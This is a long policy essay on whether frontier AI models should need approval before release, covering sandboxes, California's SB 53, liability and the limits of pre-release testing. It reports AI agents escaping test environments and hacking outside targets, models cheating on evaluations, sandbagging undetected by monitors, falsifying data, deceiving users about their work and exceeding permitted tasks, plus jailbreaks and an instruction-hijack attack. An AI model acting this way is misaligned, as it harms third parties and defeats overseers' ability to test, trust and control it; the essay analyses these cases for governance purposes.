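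Supporters reply that removing a bad rule is a legitimate result of a trial. If doctors agreed with nearly all of Doctronic's renewals and patients came to no harm, they argue, Utah would have good reason to change its law for everyone. For the test to be fair, the state has to decide in advance which results would count against the change, and publish the results either way. Otherwise, officials whose reputations are tied to a pilot will be tempted to call it a success.

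The same problem exists in a milder form inside the EU, where Marcelin warns that providers might choose the least strict sandbox. The implementing regulation sets common criteria and templates so that authorities in different countries treat firms alike. It also aims for countries to recognise each other's results, which helps honest firms but makes a lenient authority's report more valuable. Even with common templates, a poorly staffed regulator will still ask fewer questions.

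### No presumption, and little secrecy

Companies have the opposite complaint, that sandboxes give them too little. In EU law, a product that follows the official technical standards benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it complies unless someone shows otherwise. Completing a sandbox gives a firm no such presumption. Under the recitals, leaving a sandbox does not count as approval to sell the product. Authorities must take the exit report "positively into account" and speed up their own checks, but only to "a reasonable extent". Vietnam's rules are just as strict, and its certificate gives no right to offer the system to the public after the trial.

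I think this is the right choice, though it makes the sandbox less attractive. The regulator has seen an early version of the product, used by few people, and the firm may change it before launch. With a presumption, firms would also apply to get the certificate, authorities would have to examine each product as thoroughly as an official inspector, and the sandbox would become an approval process with 12 places. The EU could still offer a presumption limited to the requirements that the trial examined and the version that the firm tested.

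Confidentiality is harder to settle. A participant shows unfinished work, including its faults, to the authority that may later inspect the finished product, and Article 57 preserves that authority's enforcement powers. Under the Commission's draft, an inspector could also ask the sandbox authority for more information about the product. Officials could presume that they were free to disclose anything the firm had not marked as confidential in the plan, and a start-up without a lawyer could easily mark too little.

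Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, authorities must keep firms' trade secrets confidential, the Commission needs a firm's consent to read its exit report, and both the firm and the authority must agree before the report is published. The more firms refuse, the less their competitors and other regulators learn, which weakens the main argument for having a sandbox. Spain's guidelines suggest a compromise in which an authority can publish its legal conclusions without revealing how the product works. Article 57 also requires national authorities to publish yearly reports, or summaries of them, on incidents and lessons learned.

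### Could a sandbox hold a frontier model?

Article 57 sandboxes are not open to models themselves. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. That procedure does not include a supervised trial. A developer could bring a chat assistant built on its frontier model into the AI Office's sandbox, but the authority would examine the assistant, not the model.

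Vietnam's decree comes closest to admitting a model, because it sets specific conditions for domestic generative AI models. Vietnamese companies don't train frontier models, however, so the scheme hasn't been tested against the dangers that worry AISI or the NSA. A frontier developer in the United States would get little from the SANDBOX Act today, because there is hardly any federal regulation of frontier models to waive. That would change if Congress also passed Gottheimer's bill, because developers might ask for a waiver from the review rules unless Congress ruled that out.

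The legal definitions could be changed, but sandboxes would still be a poor fit for frontier models. A sandbox keeps harm small by limiting the number of users, but one user with the right help from a model could be enough to start an epidemic. The Hugging Face break-in involved no customers. A sandbox's time limit is also no use once a developer has published a model's weights.

Some of the sandbox procedure would still be useful. When OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners while the government assessed it, the arrangement already resembled a sandbox. With a written plan, the partners and the public would have known what the officials were looking for and when the restrictions would end, and an exit report could have recorded what the officials found.

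## The case against approval before release

Opponents of approval rules object to making developers wait for permission to release a model, though few object to testing itself. They want developers to publish what they tested and be held responsible for what goes wrong.

### What waiting costs

Trump refused to sign the May draft of his executive order, saying the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Vice President Vance had made the broader argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) sees the June order as a notable departure from that position because it accepts that the government may need some involvement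 in releases.

Opponents also argue that delay can make people less safe, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker also finds them for the programmer who has to fix them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release in April 2026, called Project Glasswing, to help defenders in this way, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Two months later, the Commerce Department's letter cut off vetted partners' access to the newer Mythos 5 for two weeks. Any flaw they would have found in that time remained open to anyone who found it another way. The harm is hard to see because nobody can list the flaws that went unfound.

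This argument holds only while defenders have better access than attackers. If everyone gets a model on the same day, criminals can use it immediately, while a hospital may need months to install the fixes. So the argument supports giving vetted defenders early access through staged release more than it supports skipping review of the public version. It does count against the June order, because the 30-day period comes before trusted partners get the model.

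### Models from abroad

An American approval rule would hold back American companies while their foreign competitors carried on. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that venture capitalists and technology executives warned during the June suspension that it gave overseas rivals a chance to catch up. It also reports that Chinese companies were already publishing the weights of models that matched leading American ones at a fraction of the cost.

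Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has published the weights of many of its models, argued in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that keeping American models closed would mostly disadvantage the United States and its allies. He thought China could steal the models anyway. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, so even a leading advocate of open weights accepts that some models may be too dangerous to release that way.

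The size of the lead shows how much a given delay matters. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, or roughly 120 days. If the developers of open-weight models keep working at the same pace while an American model waits, the wait uses up part of that lead:

| Hold before release | Share of the lead used up | Days of lead left at release |
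|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 106 |
| 30 days | 25% | 90 |
| 90 days | 75% | 30 |

Industry wanted 14 days, Trump's order allows up to 30, and the abandoned draft allowed up to 90. The full 60 days in Gottheimer's bill would use up half the lead, and the 18-day suspension in June used up 15%. The last column shows how long defenders have to use the new model before anyone can download an equally capable one whose developer can't enforce any filters. By this measure, a hold of 14 or 30 days is tolerable, but 90 days would use up most of the advantage.

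The comparison probably overstates the damage. Some developers of open-weight models train them on the answers of closed ones, and they can't do this with a model that nobody outside can use, so a hold delays them too. The developer of the held model also keeps using it internally, including to build the next one. The delays don't add up from model to model unless queues form and the waits grow. If every release waits 30 days, each arrives 30 days late, but they arrive just as often. A company that would have spent two weeks on outside tests anyway loses only 16 days to a 30-day hold.

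The comparison also assumes that a lead in general ability is equally large in every skill, but open-weight models could be closer behind in hacking than in biology, or the reverse. And the comparison leaves out the benefit of the hold, which is that reviewers may find something worth fixing.

### Who can afford a review

Large companies bear the cost of a review more easily than small ones. Suppose preparing the documents costs $5 million. That is 1% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.025% for one that takes in $20 billion. Waiting also hurts small firms more. A start-up with enough cash for a year spends about a quarter of it during a 90-day hold, while an established rival goes on selling its previous model. Vance told the Paris summit that when a big incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit.

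Sceptics can point to OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, reported by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), that Congress write the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI already has to comply with the California law, so a federal version would add little to its obligations, and overriding state laws would protect it from stricter ones.

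Lawmakers can exempt small firms by setting a threshold. David Sacks secured agreement that Trump's order should apply only to advanced models, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A revenue threshold protects start-ups best, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous. A well-funded laboratory that gave its weights away could stay below the threshold indefinitely. A threshold based on training computation would cover that laboratory, along with any start-up that trains a model of that size.

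### A political weapon

Opponents fear that a government with the power to refuse a release would use it against companies it dislikes. Their main example is the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government generally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. News Anyway reports that the government had apparently never publicly applied the label to an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge paused the designation in one case, but an appeals court refused to suspend it in the other. The export letter followed in June.

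A review law with fixed criteria would not remove this risk unless it also repealed the export powers, because officials could otherwise still use them. Courts are also slow compared with the market, so by the time a company wins its case after six months, its rivals will probably have overtaken its model.

American courts have long been wary of laws that require permission to publish. In the 1990s a mathematics student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption code. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the question was never settled. A developer that wanted to publish weights could make the same argument against an approval rule,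 but it would have to persuade judges that a file of numbers no human can read expresses something, as source code does. A company that only sells access to its model would have an even weaker claim.

### Disclosure in place of permission

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the most developed alternative to approval before release. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the catastrophic risks the law addresses, including events that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

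The law requires large developers to publish a framework every year explaining how they identify and reduce these risks. They must also publish a report on each frontier model before releasing or substantially modifying it. They must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*. Employees must have an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and whistleblowers have legal protection. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but the state doesn't decide whether a model may be released.

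*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. A rule that names a particular test may be out of date within a year, but a requirement that developers publish and follow their own plans still applies to new models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, adds that the disclosures give lawmakers evidence for better rules later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around published frameworks in state bills from New York to Michigan.

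Some opponents of approval think even this goes too far. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and impose heavy compliance burdens. Brookings, a Washington think tank, thinks much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. If so, the law adds little work for those companies and little extra safety.

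### SB 53's first year

SB 53, California's AI safety law, failed its first serious test, the Hugging Face break-in. State officials said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. The threshold therefore excluded a near miss, the kind of event regulators could learn from before anyone is harmed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

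In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

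If the numbers are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents. The state says it had trouble learning more even with subpoenas, which OpenAI allegedly answered with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Disclosure depends on the company that has the most reason to keep quiet, and even a report filed within 15 days arrives after the harm.

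Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In September he ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November he released recommendations from a panel of four experts, including Gillian Hadfield. The recommendations would cut the reporting deadline to 48 hours, have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel didn't propose that the state approve each model before release. None of this is binding until the legislature acts, and it returns on 7 December.

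### Liability after harm

Opponents of approval also argue that a developer has a reason to test if courts make it pay for the damage its model does, and that it can decide for itself which tests are worth the money. This way, no official has to predict the danger, and harmless models aren't delayed. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes holding developers of advanced AI liable even if they took reasonable care. Courts could also add punitive damages when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, to reflect what might have happened.

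Weil's proposal addresses the risk that a company causes more damage than it can pay for. A company worth $10 billion that could cause $100 billion in damage stands to lose at most a tenth of the harm, so it has too little reason to be careful. Punitive damages for near misses would make the company pay while it still can, and compulsory insurance would bring in an insurer with its own reasons to inspect the model. But someone first has to discover the near misses and trace them to the model, which is especially hard if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

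Current law is much weaker than Weil's version. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 1047 would have made developers liable, but SB 53 and the other state bills of 2025 dropped that provision. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the tech industry. An industry that opposes both approval and liability can argue only for disclosure.

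Bonta therefore had to rely on older law, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple", he said in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state seeks a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, for instance by each misleading statement, and the order could matter more than the money.

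### Monitoring and withdrawal

The June events also support opponents' preference for monitoring a model after release. The Amazon jailbreak came to light only after Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic could still train a filter against it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can add such filters repeatedly, and it learns from real users what testers didn't think to try.

Opponents would accept a power to order a model's withdrawal for dangers that a filter can't fix. Wiblin, who supports stricter rules, sees signs of large majorities in Congress for such "kill switches". The California panel's version would let officials halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure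 that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained none of these protections.

Officials can misuse a power to withdraw models just as they can misuse a power to refuse them. The clearest case of political pressure in 2026 was, in effect, a recall. A recall does more damage than a refusal because customers already depend on the product. Its advantage is that officials must act publicly against a model that people are using.

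Withdrawal also works only if the developer can stop its model. Bonta's complaint says that when an OpenAI agent escaped its isolated test environment on 20 September, the company detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel wants large developers to show that they can shut their models down.

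Neither monitoring nor withdrawal works once a developer has published the weights. Open-weight developers, who have some of the best arguments against an approval rule, therefore have the least to offer in its place. The best available answer comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for making society more resilient instead of trying to keep the technology from spreading, for example by finding and repairing software flaws faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such defences would also work against Chinese models, which an American approval rule would not cover. But they take years to build, and open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier.

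## Can a test before release find the dangers that matter?

Even opponents of approval before release expect developers to test their models, so the positions differ mainly in how much they rely on the results. Under an approval rule, a developer may sell a model that passes, and a private tester's certificate has the same effect wherever the law gives it weight. If tests miss the main dangers, both arrangements delay harmless models and officially approve harmful ones. Voluntary testing loses less of its value, because developers can still fix whatever the testers find. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 also become less useful, since developers' published reports draw on the same tests. Regulatory sandboxes depend little on these tests, because officials watch the product in use.

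Testers can show that a danger exists much more easily than they can rule one out, but an approval rule requires them to rule it out.

### Why an ability score is a minimum

When a model fails a hacking task, the tester learns only that it failed with those tools and that number of attempts. A criminal may get more out of the same model with better tools or more attempts. According to techUK, a British trade association, AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report found that models' hacking results consistently improved with better scaffolding, the software that lets a model run programs, keep notes and try again.

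Testers usually cap the computing a model may use on a task. AISI found that raising the cap changed how hard a task models could solve and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. Together with the security company Irregular, it concluded that testers need large budgets to understand what recent models can do in hacking. A tester who stops early to save money will therefore underestimate what the model can do for attackers.

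Models can do still more with human help. Many automated tests run a model alone, but an attacker with some training can notice its mistakes and correct them. Users can also retrain a model whose weights are published. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that the protection might not survive further training.

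A reviewer therefore has to leave a margin by treating a model that falls just short of a threshold as if it had crossed it. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Anthropic's draft bill would make such a margin hard to apply, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a serious risk was imminent, and a test result just short of the threshold would be poor evidence.

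### Cheating, and tests that run out of range

A score can also be too high because the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked had tried to break the rules of its hacking tests to get the answer. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the test software. AISI used another AI model to read the records, so it may have missed some attempts. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

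AISI's staff also read the records by hand before publishing a score, and they believe no undetected cheating has inflated their published results. But this checking takes time, and AISI expects its quality to fall if developers release models faster.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the worst published case. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had put this at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software, so the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR (2026) published all three versions:

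| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the resulting range runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

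METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It instead used other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That judgment may well be right, but an official with the power to approve the model would have been clearing it largely on the developer's own figures. Harder tests only postpone the problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra has already broken through AISI's Zero Energy network.

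Tests of safeguards can also make a model look better than it is. Business Standard reports that Anthropic, in an evaluation paper of November 2026, criticised the common practice of scoring models by counting refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on such a test, though a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to help. A model may also have seen the test questions during training. Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and a judge may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even if it also gives the harmful information. Anthropic recommends using fresh, varied questions and failing the whole conversation if any answer is unacceptable.

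### Models that notice the test

Conduct tests depend on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. That assumption is less safe than it used to be, because test environments contain clues that models can pick up. In April 2026 AISI reported on an AI agent in an isolated test environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred one human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models play a research assistant inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety work. When asked, Claude models could tell these scenarios from real use.

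Researchers usually measure this awareness by searching a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research did so for GPT-6 Astra before its September 2026 release, in six scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception or sabotage. OpenAI reports that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra mentioned it in 50.6% of samples.

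Astra behaved well in those scenarios. In one, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo warned that the low rates did not provide "substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, meaning whether its conduct matches what its developer intends, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the three-day test period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such evaluations.

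Testers can make a test look more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step, with another model simulating the tools. GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to tell each simulated record from the original. It mistook Astra's simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios but more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 2.8%.

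OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is the best evidence that Astra's better conduct was real. But it covers only OpenAI employees' coding tasks, and it misses any awareness of being tested that the models didn't write down. Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor, and sometimes none. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it.

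METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. In June, METR warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaved less, but it also mentioned tests more and left less reasoning to read. Either better training or better concealment would explain the improvement in conduct. METR thinks an ordinary test before release cannot tell which, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

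Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI put Astra into simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have an internet connection, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked targets outside the exercise. When AISI stated the ban on internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might have held back from real targets. AISI couldn't tell, and pointed out that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before taking real actions.

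OpenAI and AISI ranked the models differently. OpenAI's test, which offered a forbidden shortcut during very hard hacking tasks, made Astra look far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A reviewer who saw only one of these tests would have had the wrong degree of confidence in Astra's safety.

Rare misconduct is a simpler problem, and testers can solve it with more runs. Astra's 34 serious flags were roughly 0.06% of tasks. At that rate, a 500-run test would have about a 73% chance of finding nothing, while a million real tasks would produce more than 600 cases.

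This weakens the case for Gottheimer's bill less than it might seem to, because the bill covers hacking and weapons, where reviewers need to know what a model can do for a malicious user. To defeat that kind of test, a model would have to hide what it can do, and so far the evidence that models can do this comes mainly from experiments in which people told them to. A model's awareness that it is being tested matters much more for loss of control, which the bill doesn't cover.

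### Dangers that arrive before release

A model can also do harm while only its developer is using it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by insiders, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the possible harms. Autonomous systems took such actions in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, agents built on OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to US federal websites and an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to AFP's account in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that Meta and Anthropic also disclosed incidents. On 20 September an OpenAI model got around its internet block while still in training, before OpenAI had a finished product to submit for testing.

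Government testers run the same risk. During a routine hacking evaluation in the summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took what AISI called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Eastern Eye reported that researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. AISI has since tightened its security but said in October that it had more to do. Compulsory review would mean more such tests, some at agencies with less experience than AISI. The NSA would need test environments as secure as the developers' own, and several of those have failed.

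NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, responded that developers need strong safeguards and live oversight from the start, and that detecting incidents afterwards "will not be enough". AISI followed on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the emerging challenges for developers and the practices they most urgently need. It concerns how companies build models, which a review at release can't change.

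Developers have begun to add earlier checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees and again before it goes to customers. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environments. These checks come at the right time, but OpenAI runs them itself. Of the proposals for outside scrutiny, embedded evaluators and the California panel's independent testing during training come closest to covering the same period.

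A test at release is still useful because a stranger who wants help with a biological weapon usually can't use the model before then. If the model's weights will be published, the days before publication are the last chance to prevent that access.

### What testers have caught

Pre-release testing has its best record on jailbreaks. AISI and CAISI have reported weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters, and the companies have repaired them before release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly 40 times as long. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, since developers also look for jailbreaks. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every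 system it had tested by December 2025. Needing several hours of expert work will deter a casual user, but probably not a hostile intelligence service.

Tests have also stopped a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived users more than its predecessor had, sometimes giving a false account of what it had done, and that it went beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had been trying to fix a tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and a model that persists is also more likely to overstep its limits.

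Supporters of compulsory review can take the episode as proof that tests find serious faults in time, while opponents can reply that the developer found them and acted without a law requiring it to. The delay seems to have been short, since OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a later version, on 17 November. Events might have gone differently at a company with less money, or in a month without the Hugging Face scandal.

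GPT-6 Astra shows how much depends on who decides which test results should stop a release. The model's system card contains AISI's finding that it attacked outside targets in simulation, but OpenAI judged it safer than its predecessor based on the company's own tests and released it. Conduct beyond the authorised task did count against the later GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently, but it made both decisions itself. An approval rule would give those decisions to officials, who would face the same conflicting test results.

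Pre-release testing has clearly missed at least one jailbreak, which Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 within days of its launch. How serious the miss was depends on whose account of the danger is right.

### What would settle the question

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI and attributes it to the speed of technological change. To gather the missing evidence on pre-release testing, testers could record before each frontier model's release which dangers they had looked for, what they had found and how confident they were. A year later, someone else could compare that record with what had happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and Fable 5 would already provide three instructive entries.

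The comparison would work best for common harms such as fraud, hacking and jailbreaks. Disasters are too rare to count, and a fault that a developer fixed causes no harm to compare. The record would also need results that testers can't publish today. METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR didn't change any of its conclusions because of this. It warns readers not to treat its report as formal oversight.

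In an auditing game, one team secretly trains a model to hide an ability or a bad habit, and another team tries to find it. AISI has used such a game to compare ten ways of detecting models that underperform on purpose. Repeating it with the time and access that testers get before a real launch would show how often they miss a problem known to be there. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise on their own in training.

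The other experiment is to test released models again six months later, with better tools and larger budgets. Reviewers could use the rise in scores to decide how large a margin to leave above a pre-launch result. If the rise were small and testers found most of the planted faults, the case for approval rules on hacking and weapons would be much stronger. If testers missed many of the planted habits, officials could still use conduct tests to hold a model back, but would have little basis for clearing one.

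## How long does a test take, and when does a queue form?

A tester who returns to a model six months after its launch can take as long as the work needs. Before a launch, outside testers have had from three days to more than five weeks. Gottheimer's bill would allow reviewers up to 60 days, but they could use all of that time only if they were free to start when the model arrived.

### How long testers have had

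Developers rarely publish their test windows. The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which covers eight developers and relies partly on a survey the developers filled in. Its windows for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 are therefore what the companies reported. Charnock and colleagues took the Anthropic figures from the company's reports.

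| Model | Tester | Access before release | What the tester did | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | A week or less, from 22 September | Looked for self-preservation and awareness of being tested, and varied the test environments | Had an early snapshot of the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Looked for deception | Worried that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests |
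| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Nine organisations, among them METR, AISI and CAISI | Two to three weeks for the longest continuous access | Tested hacking, biology, deception and autonomy, and tried jailbreaks | Needed OpenAI's approval to publish work done before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed outside groups | Three to five weeks | Tested autonomy, hacking, weapons and risks to society | Could only send questions and read answers, up to a cap |
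| Grok-4 (2025) | Unnamed outside groups | More than five weeks | Not published | Faced a cap on questions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not published | Gave the model long software tasks | Got no robust measurement, because the model cheated |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | Three days | Ran six scenarios that tempted the model to deceive or sabotage | Cited the short period and the model's awareness of being tested |

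Apollo had less time to test GPT-6 Astra than Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier, although Astra is far more capable. Grok-4 had the longest window, but xAI didn't name the testers, so outsiders can't ask them how they used the time. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

The sources disagree about how long METR had access to GPT-5 before its release. METR's report, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, puts it at four weeks, but OpenAI's survey answer implies at most three. Both could be right if METR's access was interrupted, because the survey asked about continuous access.

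The EU sets the clearest standard for comparison. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of its code, calls for enough time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days", or four calendar weeks, as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, and it extends the same terms to outside testers. Among the windows in the table, only Grok-4's was certainly that long, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's may have been. By METR's own count, its work on GPT-5 just reached that length.

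The code ties testing time to the risk and to how new the method is, so 20 business days isn't a fixed minimum. The developer must also find its testers first. Under the code, a developer can be excused for having no qualified tester only after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A developer with no testers lined up could therefore need eight weeks from the call to the last result.

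### What more time buys

Charnock and colleagues think testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. These testers can try simple prompts, run public benchmarks and reuse existing tools. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one, write software to help the model perform at its best, or repeat a run that failed. But with a longer window, the developer's staff must supervise the testers for longer, the release may slip, and the model may change during testing.

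Extra time can change a test's conclusion, as it did in the US centre's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre had early access and later attacked the released product. Its team found two new security flaws but at first believed that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, and the attack worked about half the time.

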